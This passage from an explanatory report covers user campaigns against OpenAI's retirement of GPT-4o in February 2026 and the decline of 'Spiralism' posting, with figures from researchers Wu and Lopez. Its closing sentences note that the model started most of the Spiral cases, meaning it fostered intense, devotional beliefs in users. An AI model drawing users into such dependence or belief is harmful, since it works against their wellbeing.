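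The second campaign failed. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement about two weeks in advance and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Supporters pleaded with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the hosts of a live podcast with him received thousands of messages about the model during the show, according to Fortune (2026). Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The total is a poor measure of devotion because some users questioned whether the replacement was adequate or the decision reasonable.

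The effect of the withdrawals on Spiralism is harder to determine. Lopez noticed a clear decline from August 2025 and attributed it to the first removal. But GPT-4o came back within days, and she also thought the most intense posting had peaked in June and July. The decline may have started before the removal, or the restored model may have behaved differently, as many users suspected.

By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral. Posts fell sharply after the final retirement, according to a report in The Verge summarized by TechRepublic. In August, however, she described about half of her original accounts as active and devoted to the subject. Both figures are round and may come from the same count. If they are separate, almost none of the people still posting in March had stopped by August, although the model that started most of the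 cases was gone. Many could have continued with other chatbots, using the descriptions they had saved.
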